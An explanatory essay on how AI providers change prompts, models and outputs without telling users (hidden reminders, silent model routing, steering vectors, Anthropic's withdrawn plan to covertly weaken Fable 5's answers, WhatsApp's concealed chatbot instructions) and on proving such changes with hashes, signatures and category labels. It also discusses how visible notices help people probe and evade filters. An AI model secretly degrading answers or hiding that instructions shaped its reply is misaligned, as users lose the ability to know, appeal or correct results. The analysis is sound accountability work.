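# Can AI providers prove what they changed in a conversation without revealing it?

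## What do AI providers change in a conversation without showing it?

A hidden intervention is a change that an AI provider makes to the prompt, the model or the output of a conversation without showing it to the user. The provider is the company that runs the chatbot, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT or Anthropic with Claude. The chatbot uses a large language model, a program that takes in a text and continues it piece by piece. Between the user's message and the answer, the provider's software assembles the text that the model will read, picks a model, and inspects its output. The provider can change something at each of these steps.

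Many of these changes serve safety. Providers run safety classifiers, which are separate models or detectors that score a conversation and trigger an intervention when the score passes a threshold. The intervention may be a warning that the software adds to the user's message, or a fallback, where a different, usually weaker, model answers the flagged request. A provider can tell the user that it intervened while keeping the details secret, but the user then has to trust that this is true. Whether the provider can prove that it made a change, and of what kind, without revealing the content is an open question.

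### One request from start to finish

Take an invented case. A user pastes the lyrics of a recent song into a chatbot and asks for a translation. A copyright classifier reads the message and its score passes the threshold, so the provider's software appends a 40-word reminder to the message:

> The last message may contain copyrighted song lyrics. Do not reproduce or translate them in full, even if the user claims to own them. Briefly summarize the song's meaning instead, and do not mention this reminder.

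The user never sees these words. They get a paragraph about the song's themes instead of a translation, and have to guess why. They might think the model is poor at the language or that it misread the request.

Real providers have rules much like this one. In September 2026 Anthropic added a passage to the instructions for one of its models that bars it from reproducing song lyrics in whole or in part (Anthropic (2026), in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1*). The ban covers lines that a person pastes in one at a time and describes as their own song, and it exempts songs first published before 1929. The programmer Simon Willison, who tracks these texts, connected the passage to a lawsuit that two music publishers had just brought against Anthropic (Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*). Anthropic's rule is public, unlike the reminder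 in the invented case.

**The system prompt.** The text the model reads begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the provider places before the conversation. Some providers publish at least part of theirs. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model. It uses that version in some chats with web search turned off, and unpublished versions in other chats.

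Willison found one of the gaps. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool the model can use to end abusive conversations, but the model could recite detailed rules for using it. When he asked where the rules came from, the model described further blocks after the core prompt, covering tools, memory and search. This account may be wrong, since models can misdescribe their input, but it is consistent with Anthropic's statement that unpublished versions exist. Users see none of this text in the chat window.

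**The user's message and added material.** The software usually sends other material with the user's message, such as files, search results or notes from earlier chats. Anthropic warns users of its Fable models that its safety checks also cover this material, so content the user never typed can trigger a block.

Some attachments exist only for safety. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier conversations that showed signs of suicide, self-harm or intent to harm others. ChatGPT uses the notes in later conversations when it detects a serious risk. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and did not state whether users can read them. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. That is a good score, but some notes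 may still contain mistakes, which users cannot correct if they cannot see the notes.

Instructions to a support chatbot can also be placed in the company help pages it consults. On 8 October 2026 Dan Saltman of Redact, a privacy software company, found text in WhatsApp's help pages that browsers never displayed. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) reports 102 such blocks on 80 of the 545 pages he read. Most were harmless. One, on the page about deleting an account, covered users who had lost their phone or number. It instructed the AI to explain the waiting periods for automatic deletion and added: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." Another barred the AI from citing privacy laws whenever a user mentioned lawyers or courts, even if the user brought up those laws first. WhatsApp's own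 privacy policy for Europe tells users that they may complain to a regulator.

WhatsApp told the magazine WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot, that a bug had exposed them, and that it did not want the chatbot to give legal advice. WIRED's journalists found the instructions in archived copies of the pages, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026). By 18 October WhatsApp had removed all 102 blocks. The removal shows only that the instructions are no longer on the public pages. WhatsApp described the exposure as the bug and defended the aim of the instructions, so the chatbot may still receive them by another route. Hetzscholdt (2026) pointed out in *Meta’s hidden WhatsApp chatbot instructions reveal a troubling practice* that Redact had not tested whether the chatbot obeyed them.

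**Text that the provider adds or rewrites.** The closest documented counterpart to the reminder in the song example is a list in Anthropic's published prompts. The latest version, dated 9 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), tells the model that Anthropic may send it reminders or warnings "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". Four of the six have names that point to a subject (cyber_warning, ethics_reminder, image_reminder and ip_reminder), and the other two are system_warning and long_conversation_reminder. The prompt describes only the last of these, as text that Anthropic appends to the person's message to help the model keep to its instructions in long chats. "IP" presumably stands for intellectual property, in which case ip_reminder would be the one to expect after a page of song lyrics.

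A user who finds this list learns that such reminders exist, but not whether one arrived in a particular chat or what it contained. In the same passage, Anthropic promises that its reminders will never loosen the model's restrictions. It also warns the model that users can type text inside tags and pass it off as a message from Anthropic. The model also has trouble telling genuine reminders from forged ones, because both reach it as plain text, and it has to judge them by what they ask for.

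Image generators often rewrite the user's prompt. When OpenAI opened its image model DALL·E 3 to developers in late 2023, its software rewrote each prompt before the image model received it, partly for safety and partly to add detail. It returned the new wording with the picture, in a field named revised_prompt, so developers could compare it with the original. A service can just as easily rewrite the prompt and return only the picture.

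The provider decides which model answers, even if the user has picked one from a menu. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Users noticed the switching that month, and many objected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch was temporary and happened message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that the switch was obvious only to users who asked.

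OpenAI later confirmed the practice in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. All this describes the autumn of 2025. By May 2026 ChatGPT had a newer default model, and the router may no longer work the same way.

When a safeguard blocks a request to one of Anthropic's Fable models or to Opus 5, another model currently answers. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label on the response with the name of the model that wrote it (Anthropic, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*). For requests about building frontier language models, this kind of visible fallback replaced silent safeguards that Anthropic had announced for Fable 5 in June 2026 and then withdrew after protests (Willison, 2026; changelog in Anthropic, 2026).

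A provider can also change the model's internal computation without changing the prompt. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers holds an internal state, which is a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers can find a steering vector, a direction in the space of these states that corresponds to a trait, for instance by averaging the states for texts with the trait and subtracting the average for texts without it. While the model runs, the provider can replace a state *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the steering vector and *α* sets the strength. This shifts the output toward the trait, or away from it if *α* is negative.

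The second method is parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT). The provider trains a small set of extra weights, often less than one per cent of the model's size, and loads them on top of the original model for the requests it chooses.

Anthropic publicly demonstrated this sort of control in May 2024. For about a day, it offered a version of Claude in which it had amplified the internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated answers. Users knew about the change because Anthropic had announced it. Otherwise, they would have seen only strange answers. In the song case, a provider could get much the same reply without the 40 words by steering the model away from translating lyrics, and there would be no text to disclose.

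Another classifier, the output filter, can check the model's answer while the model writes it or afterwards. In mid-2026, OpenAI described such a check for its GPT-5.6 models in Codex, its coding tool, and in its API. While the check runs, a Codex user sees that the request "requires additional safety checks". An answer that passes continues; otherwise, the user sees "This content can't be shown". The user may retry with a faster, less capable model, and OpenAI promises that this control will not switch models silently.

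Users have to guess what caused these notices. After an account sends many requests that look risky, the checks can run on everything it sends, including questions unrelated to biology or cybersecurity. A filter can also act without any notice. If it deleted a sentence from the middle of an answer, the remaining text would look complete.

### Five levels of disclosure

Providers differ in how much they reveal. They could say nothing, publish everything, or do something in between, and the song case shows what each option would mean for the user.

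| Level | What the user with the song lyrics receives | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A summary in place of a translation | WhatsApp's notes, until Saltman found them |
| The fact of an intervention | "We added an instruction to your message." | Newer notice of extra checks from OpenAI |
| Its category | The same notice, with the word "copyright" | Older notices from OpenAI, which named cybersecurity or biology |
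| A fingerprint of its content | The category and a code computed from the 40 words | None of the cases above |
| The full text | The 40 words themselves | Rewritten prompts from DALL·E 3 |

The middle three levels are partial disclosure, in which the user learns that an intervention happened, and perhaps its kind, but not its content. Providers do not always disclose more over time. OpenAI's older notices referred to "possible cybersecurity risk" or "possible biological safety risk", while the newer one mentions only safety checks, so the user has to open the help page to learn which subjects are involved.

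A higher level gives the user more information, but no more proof that it is accurate. Even with the full text, the user has to trust that the provider used it. A service could return one rewritten prompt with the picture and give the image model a different one, and the developer would have no way to tell. The chatbot's own account is even weaker evidence, because it depends on the text in question. Willison uses a rival company's model to summarise changes in Claude's prompts because he does not trust Claude to describe instructions that may be influencing it.

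### Hashes and signatures

Nearly every scheme for proving a hidden intervention uses two standard cryptographic tools, which make it easier to hold a provider to its statements.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. The most widely used method, SHA-256, turns any input, from one word to a whole film, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives an unrelated one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The only known way to recover an input from its hash is to guess inputs and try them. It is also infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash, because the best known general attack would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts, a number with 39 digits.

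The provider can compute a hash *h* = *H*(*r*) of the hidden reminder *r*, give *h* to the user today, and keep *r* to itself. If it shows *r* to an auditor a year later, the auditor can compute the hash again and compare. A match means that this is the exact text from which the provider computed *h*, since even an extra space at the end would change the hash. If the text is short or predictable, someone who suspects the wording can hash their guess and see whether it matches. Mixing in random data before hashing prevents this, and is the main step from a plain hash to a cryptographic commitment.

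A digital signature shows who issued a message, which a hash alone cannot do. The provider creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one private, and publishes the other. Software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature, a short string of data. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed that message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. Web browsers use the same method when they open a secure page.

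For the song request, the provider might sign a statement containing the number of the response, the time, the category "copyright" and the hash *h*, and the user would keep it. If the provider later presents a milder reminder as the one it used, that reminder's hash will differ from *h*, and the user can show both hashes to a court or a journalist. The provider could disown the signed statement only by claiming that somebody stole its key.

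Hashes and signatures can't prove that a provider's statement is true. A provider could hash a harmless sentence, sign the hash, and send the model something else. The signature would still be valid, because it shows that the provider signed that sentence's hash but not that the model received the sentence.

### Two claims to prove

The provider in the song case would be making two separate claims: "this text was added" and "this classifier fired".

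The first claim is that the model produced this particular reply from an input that contained *r*, and that *r* has the hash *h* the user received. The model read the system prompt *s*, the user's message *m* and *r*, in that order. The second claim is that a classifier *C* had already scored the message, and that the score reached the threshold *t* then in force, so *C*(*m*) ≥ *t*.

Either claim can be true while the other is false. A provider might add the copyright reminder to every message from one troublesome customer and attribute it to a classifier that never ran. Or the classifier might fire and the provider might only record that, without changing the message. As far as anyone has shown, the second claim doesn't apply to the WhatsApp notes. Their condition, that a user mentions lawyers or courts, was written in the notes, and the chatbot had to decide whether it applied. A provider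 with that design could prove every word it added without any classifier having run.

The two claims also require the provider to keep different things secret. For the first, it has to hide the 40 words of the reminder. For the second, it has to hide a classifier, which may itself be a large model, and the classifier's threshold, while still convincing the user that this specific classifier judged the message. Even then, the user would know only that the score was high. A classifier that detects the form of a song may flag lyrics the user wrote just as readily.

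## Why would a provider hide an intervention, and what does hiding cost?

The fullest public record of a provider deliberately hiding interventions concerns Claude Fable 5. Anthropic announced silent safeguards for this model on 9 June 2026, withdrew them within two days, and explained both decisions.

### The Fable 5 case

Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small number of vetted partners, but Fable 5 has more safeguards. Anthropic used a visible fallback to the older Opus 4.8 for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model.

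Anthropic treated requests about developing frontier language models, meaning the most capable ones, differently. It used another classifier to detect them, and its examples were pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic wrote on page 13 of a 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests of a new model, that it would make Fable less effective on these requests without telling the user. Fable would still answer, but a modified prompt, a steering vector or PEFT would weaken the answer. Willison reproduced the passage, including Anthropic's estimate that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

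*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), a post published the same day, drew attention to the clause. Jonathon Ready runs a small travel app that uses a ranking model he trained himself, and he could not tell whether such work counted as frontier development. If Claude gave him bad advice about it, he saw no way to find out whether Claude had made a mistake, his problem had no solution, or a hidden restriction had applied.

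Many researchers were angrier, and Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he found the visible cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to them, and he called the hidden safeguard the damaging part.

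Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic gave in late on Wednesday 10 June. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they already did for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic kept the restriction itself. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company defended it partly on national security grounds, because it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their own AI chips.

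Anthropic published the revised card on 11 June. Section 1.5 of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 now describes the visible fallback in the apps. In the API, the interface for developers, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason with a category, labelled "frontier_llm" in its documentation. The section no longer includes the 0.03% estimate. Anthropic also wrote there that it had prioritized the robustness and coverage of its classifiers to launch sooner, and would work on their precision afterwards.

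Section 7.6 still discusses the original safeguards because Anthropic had studied whether they might harm the model's welfare. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what looked like distress. The version Anthropic launched did not increase the signs of distress. The reasoning failures matter to users too, because they show that changing a model while it runs can do more damage than the safeguard's designers intended. A user who encountered such a failure would have had no reason to suspect that a safeguard caused it.

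### The argument from probing

Anthropic explained why it originally chose an invisible safeguard in a statement to developers, which Willison (2026) reproduced. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim an invisible one more narrowly and ship it quickly, with very few false positives (harmless requests that the classifier flags by mistake).

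Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of new models, explained the case for hiding a downgrade in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A visible downgrade, he wrote, gives everyone an "oracle" that reveals whether a request trips the classifier. This makes evasion much easier, so the provider has to compensate with a filter that catches far more than it needs to. He thought that, judged only by the answers users would get, the hidden version was the friendliest option that met Anthropic's requirements, but he still considered it a serious mistake for reasons of trust.

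The visible filters were broad at launch. On 10 June Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and the question triggered a downgrade. A pseudonymous tester, seconds0, gave the model 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test. The filters blocked 43 of them (36%), including all 15 on high-school biology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered every question. The tester chose sensitive subjects on purpose, so the 36% rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of early sessions involved no fallback. But when the company made its frontier-development safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives.

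The biology filter's later history fits the argument less well. In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that an update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The filter stayed visible throughout. Anthropic had rewritten the rules that define what the classifier should catch, described harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. So much of the filter's original breadth came from launching early, and visibility did not make it permanent. This is consistent with Anthropic's remark that visible safeguards take time, but the remaining argument for secrecy is only that it lets a provider ship a few weeks or months sooner.

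In cybersecurity, by contrast, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's visible filter, and on 12 June the US government put export controls on the model, which led Anthropic to suspend it. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier, described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often than before.

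It is unclear whether secrecy would have helped. The Amazon researchers were asking for flaws in software, and anyone who receives a list of flaws can check whether they are real. Advice on training a large model is much slower to check, since an error may show up only after an expensive training run. Because of that delay, hiding works best on the kind of request Anthropic chose it for, but also does the most harm there to anyone flagged by mistake.

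Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that by September the cybersecurity filters also produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, though they still triggered more often than Opus 5's. None of these updates gives a rate for the frontier-development classifier, so it can't be compared directly with the hidden version. The 0.03% figure would not settle the comparison anyway, because it was Anthropic's own forecast of all affected traffic and did not separate correct flags from false ones.

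### What hiding costs the user

How much a 0.03% rate affects trust depends on who is asking. Suppose Fable gives weak answers to 5% of ordinary requests by mistake. Across all traffic, the safeguard would then account for about one weak answer in 170, and most users who suspected sabotage would be wrong.

However, Anthropic expected the affected requests to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would affect 30% of their requests and account for roughly nine in ten of their weak answers. If they sent 1% of all traffic, it would affect 3% of their requests and account for about four in ten of their weak answers. Someone in Ready's position doesn't know whether his organisation is one of them, so he can't tell whether to rephrase the question, give up on the idea or change tools.

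A hidden safeguard can also make people suspicious even if it never affects them. Mowshowitz argued that having 3% of queries come from users who worry about hidden changes is much worse than openly downgrading 0.3% of queries. He noticed that many people on Twitter were already sure that the real rate of intervention was far above 0.03%. Anthropic had no good way to convince them otherwise, because it is hard for outsiders to detect or rule out an intervention that affects so few requests.

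Users cannot appeal a decision they don't know about. The question about protein triggered a downgrade, then got a normal answer a day later. Complaints may not have led to the fix, but people could post the example and Anthropic could see it. If the safeguard had been hidden, the company would have lost most of this feedback and might have gone on believing that its classifier made very few mistakes.

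Hidden interventions can also distort research results. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on the coding test Terminal-Bench, the model scored 84.3%, against 88.0% for Mythos 5. Anthropic could report that 20.9% of Fable's trials had run into a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8, which probably explains the gap. An outside team testing a model with hidden safeguards would have seen only the lower score. The problem is worse for a team that uses Claude as a research tool. If the team compares two ways of training a model and Claude covertly writes poor code for one of them, the team may publish a false result.

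One danger Anthropic examined in its risk assessment for Fable was that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers. Mowshowitz pointed to the tension between that concern and a safeguard that weakened such research by design.

He also made the fair point in Anthropic's defence that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see. For example, companies train their models to avoid sexual or violent material, and users get no notice when this shapes an answer. But training changes the model for everyone, so a tester who finds a suppressed output can publish it and others can repeat the test. A safeguard that switches on for particular conversations is much harder to document, because another person's test may not trigger it.

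### When secrecy is easier to defend

A provider has a better case for hiding an intervention when someone is trying to copy its model. In distillation, a developer sends a model many requests and trains a new model on the answers. If each altered answer carried a notice, the copier would know which ones to throw away. Without notices, the copier trains on the altered answers too, which makes the copy worse. Someone breaking the terms of service on this scale has a weak claim to a warning and may have no legitimate use for it.

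Anthropic's concern about foreign adversaries is similar. Mowshowitz accepted that terms of service and account bans do almost nothing to stop them. He also accepted that a company may legitimately keep others from using its model to build a competitor.

The provider has to know whom it is dealing with, which is difficult because a classifier is given only the request, not the sender's identity or purpose. A graduate student with an unusual question about training may therefore get the same treatment as a foreign laboratory. The original card of 9 June also listed distillation among the subjects with visible safeguards, so Anthropic was willing to warn suspected copiers from the start, even though secrecy seems easiest to justify in their case.

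### How much does a notice give away?

Information theory gives an upper limit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an intervention happens with probability *p*, a notice that reports whether it happened carries on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

This is at most 1 bit per query, when *p* is one half. At Anthropic's rate of 0.03%, it is about 0.004 bits, because the answer is nearly always "no". A label that names one of five equally likely kinds of intervention carries log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In practice, a label gives the user less information, because people who have just asked about viruses can guess that the filter concerned biology.

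Feedback of this kind helps people get around a filter, and it adds up over many requests. The number of bits leaked does not measure the harm, because one bit about a request for weapons matters more than a thousand bits about song lyrics. A provider that stays silent still leaks some information, since a noticeably worse answer hints at an intervention.

### Coarser, later or more selective notices

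A provider worried about probing could reveal less without hiding everything, most simply by using coarser labels. If Anthropic replaced five equally likely labels with the single word "safety", each notice would reveal up to 2.3 fewer bits of information. But the notice would still reveal that the filter had fired, which is what Anthropic wanted to hide in the Fable case in June. Coarser labels also make it harder for users to complain, because they no longer know which rule they supposedly broke.

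Delaying disclosure does more to limit what an attacker learns. Suppose a customer sends 10,000 requests a month and the safeguard alters three of them on average. Immediate notices would carry about 39 bits of information over the month. A single message at the end of the month giving the number of altered requests would carry fewer than 3 bits, if the interventions fall at random, and wouldn't reveal which requests they were. An attacker would learn little, and only later, perhaps after the provider had changed the filter. A research team could still find out before publication that the safeguard had interfered with its work.

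The team couldn't repair the damage with only a number, so the provider might eventually have to identify the affected requests. By then the user may have acted on a bad answer. An appeal also requires that someone kept the conversation. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention policy with Fable, and if the provider deleted the data before the notice arrived, there would be nothing to review.

The provider could also send quick, detailed notices only to users it has vetted. Anthropic already checks identities and purposes for its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it says gives approved users access to Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards. A provider could use the same kind of check to decide who learns about interventions. A university group that evaluates models would be an obvious candidate.

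Vetting is slow, however, and it favours established institutions over people like Ready. It can also fail under pressure. When June's export controls required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut out all users. An adversary may also get hold of a vetted account.

Mowshowitz would rather see a provider ban accounts, remove people from Fable or admit only approved users than make hidden changes. These measures are harsher, but the people affected know they have been restricted. If the safeguard stays hidden, a delayed notice seems the best compromise for frontier development, where an attacker gains most from quick feedback and a researcher can often still correct a result a month later. It would be a poor choice for medical questions, because the user may act on the answer the same day.

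### What partial disclosure would have changed

Anthropic disclosed the policy in June, including the three methods it might use, but did not disclose whether the policy had applied to a particular request. A notice with the words "frontier model development" would have told users when it had. Ready could then have taken his question to another model, and testers could have set the altered answers aside. People flagged by mistake would have had a specific example to complain about.

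Such a notice would not have addressed Howard's objection to Anthropic keeping the strongest tools for itself. It also would not have made the classifier more accurate or shown users how far a steering vector had pushed the model. Willison welcomed the change to visible fallback and added that dropping this category of refusals entirely would be much better.

It would also have been only a statement by Anthropic. The company now promises developers that they will see every fallback, but nothing in the response lets them check this. A user who gets a poor answer from Fable without a notice still has to take Anthropic's word that no hidden safeguard was involved.

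## What does a category label tell the user?

A category label is a short public name for the kind of policy a provider applied, such as "cyber" or "bio". It is the easiest form of partial disclosure, since the provider only has to send an extra word with the response. The most developed example in use is in Anthropic's API for Claude. In 2025, when a classifier stopped a request, the API returned the word "refusal" with no reason and left developers to write their own message for users.

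### The Claude refusal object

When a classifier stops a request today, the developer's program receives a normal response whose *stop_reason* field contains "refusal". Another field, *stop_details*, holds a category and a written explanation, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Anthropic advises developers to show the explanation to users but not to build software around it, because the wording can change. The category is therefore the part a program can count and compare over time.

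Anthropic currently documents five categories, plus an empty value called null. The category affects the price. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for some refusals even when the model produced no output.

| Category | When Anthropic uses it | Charge for a refusal before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | The request could enable cyber harm, such as malware | No |
| bio | The request could enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
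| frontier_llm | The request could help develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | The request asks the model to write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | The request falls under another part of the usage policy | No |
| null | The refusal fits no named category | No |

When the category is null, the explanation is null too, so the user learns only that a classifier refused. Anthropic calls null "a normal, permanent value, not a placeholder", so developers should not expect a later version to supply a category. In June, Fortune (2026) reported the company's promise to give a reason for every flagged API request. That promise covered only the frontier-development safeguard, and other safeguards can still return null.

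The list has grown since Fable 5 came out. On launch day, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) told developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that the safety checks blocked requests in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's thinking. They didn't list the silent safeguard against frontier model development. The list of blocks was still accurate, because that safeguard weakened answers without blocking them, but a careful reader could have wrongly concluded that Anthropic intervened in only three areas.

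The same limitation affects the song example. Anthropic fills in *stop_details* only when a classifier refuses a request. If the provider adds a reminder to the prompt or applies a steering vector, the model finishes its answer normally and the field is null. The Claude API documentation lists no label for these interventions.

Some fallbacks also lack a label. If a developer has turned on automatic fallback and a classifier refuses a message, the response contains a marker with the names of both models and the category that caused the switch. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send messages in that conversation straight to the fallback model. Those responses include the name of the model that answered but have no marker, because no classifier refused those messages. The developer has to look back to the earlier response for the reason, and end users see it only if the developer's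 app displays it.

### What OpenAI and Google return

OpenAI uses its cybersecurity error code, *cyber_policy*, for two different events. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a customer has an agreement that OpenAI will not retain its data, the code can mean that a classifier flagged one request. For other customers, it means that suspicious traffic passed a threshold and OpenAI has temporarily revoked access to the model. The revocation can cover a whole organisation, so an employee with a harmless question may get the error because of a colleague's requests.

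The reasons given for other subjects are vaguer. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes delayed answers, general errors and a block on an individual end user, whose later requests return "identifier blocked". OpenAI currently uses these blocks for risky activity in biology or chemistry, but neither subject appears in the error. The company cannot yet unblock an individual identifier, so the person may lose access permanently without learning why. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* lists 18 error codes for responses, and the only one that mentions a content policy is for images.

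Google gives more detail in some cases than in others. Its *Safety settings* for the Gemini API lists four codes for a blocked request: *safety*, *jailbreak*, *prohibited_content* and *blocklist*. When an adjustable filter blocks an answer on Google's cloud service, the developer also gets a score for each of four harm categories and a mark on the one responsible. In an example from Google's *Safety and content filters*, dangerous content has a probability score of 0.95 and is marked "blocked", while hate speech, harassment and sexual content score below 0.25.

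These scores would help an attacker probe the filter, because the attacker could see whether each new wording came closer to passing. Google can accept this risk because customers set the filters' thresholds themselves, and the filters are off by default on recent models. Google returns no such scores for the protections that customers cannot adjust.

Google's catch-all code is OTHER. In *Gemini-2.5-flash returning finishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports sending a picture of a product order and getting back OTHER with no explanation. The request worked after the user painted over the names and addresses, and a reply confirmed that a filter for personal data had caused the block. Google documents a code for sensitive personal information in answers, SPII, but this user had to find the reason by experiment.

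### What a useful list of categories needs

The categories shouldn't overlap, so that two people looking at the same case would choose the same label. Anthropic's list allows overlap: a request for malware that sabotages a DNA sequencer could be "cyber" or "bio", but the field holds only one value. A provider could publish rules for which label takes priority, or return both.

The list also has to cover every case, which a catch-all category does only formally. Anthropic defines "general_harms" as the parts of its usage policy outside the four more specific categories, and any other refusal gets null. The documentation gives no example of a refusal that would get null.

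Users need public definitions with examples of what each category does and doesn't cover. Anthropic provides short definitions and warns that harmless work can also trigger most of the categories. But the category names differ between its products. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Anthropic's help page for app users, uses "distillation" for what the API labels "reasoning_extraction". Someone who uses both products has to infer from the billing rules that the two names mean the same category.

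Finally, a label should be narrow enough that the user knows what to do next. For example, Anthropic's documentation explains that "reasoning_extraction" is often triggered by a prompt with a section for the model to fill with its thoughts, and suggests asking for a short explanation instead. A user who gets "general_harms" has no such advice and may not know which part of the request to change. But a provider may reasonably be more specific about copyright than about weapons because of the risk of probing.

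### Three facts in one word

A single label can leave unclear whether it refers to the classifier that fired, the policy it enforced, or what the provider did as a result. Anthropic's own texts differ on this. In the launch guide, Bricken and colleagues told developers that the category shows which classifier blocked them, while the documentation defines it as the policy area.

The difference matters because providers can combine these parts in many ways. In the song case, a classifier that detects lyrics might enforce a general copyright policy, or it might enforce a contract with one music publisher. The provider might respond by blocking the request, switching models or adding the 40-word reminder. The word "copyright" fits all of these. A clearer notice would have separate fields:

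- Detector: song lyrics, version 3
- Policy: copyright, section 2
- Action: text added to the user's message

A user who pasted a poem could use the detector's name to complain that it had misclassified the poem's form, and the policy field to look up the rule. The action field matters most to researchers, who need to know whether the answer came from the model they chose and the prompt they wrote.

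Anthropic's documentation from June shows that its fallback marker then named only the two models. The marker now also includes the category that triggered the switch, which separates the action from the reason. It still doesn't identify the classifier or its version.

### Evidence from content moderation

The largest experiment in giving users reasons by category is on social media and online shops. The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires online platforms to send users a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict content. A copy goes to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Platforms fill in a form the Commission designed, choosing from its categories and writing their own text in other fields.

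*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) studied 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. The platforms cited a breach of their own terms of service as the ground for 99.8% of decisions and illegality for 0.2%. By the formula for notices in the previous section, the field that records the ground carries about 0.02 bits of information per decision, compared with 1 bit if the two grounds were equally common.

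However, fewer than 99.8% of the statements were vague, because some that cited a breach of the terms also gave a specific second reason. Google Shopping, which filed more than half of all the statements, often gave precise reasons. For example, it attributed 37% of its terms-of-service decisions to promotional text over a product image.

Other platforms also used the second field as a catch-all. Facebook filed nearly 13 million statements, and every one that concerned its terms cited section 3.2. TikTok cited "Community Guidelines", the name of its entire rulebook, as the ground in 26% of cases.

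The field for the facts of the case was even less useful, although it is mandatory and allows up to 5,000 characters. Google Shopping pasted the same paragraph into 99.5% of its statements. TikTok used the same sentence in 98.5% of its statements, disclosing only that it had begun the investigation itself. Facebook and Instagram each used two sentences, one for content and one for accounts.

AliExpress did much better, writing specific explanations for about 173,000 decisions on illegal content. For instance, it told one seller that a product resembled another company's logo. Its category field was nearly useless, since the "legal ground" for two thirds of these decisions was "Illegal Content". A platform can therefore give specific reasons at scale, and a poor label matters less when a good explanation accompanies it.

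These figures describe the public copies. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that the database has to exclude personal data, so the notices users received may have contained more information. The sample is also from the database's first months, when platforms were still adapting to it.

A larger study, *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023), examined all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the first 100 days. It compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all at X. It also concluded that the Commission's form did not fully suit what platforms needed to report, so not every poor entry was the platforms' fault.

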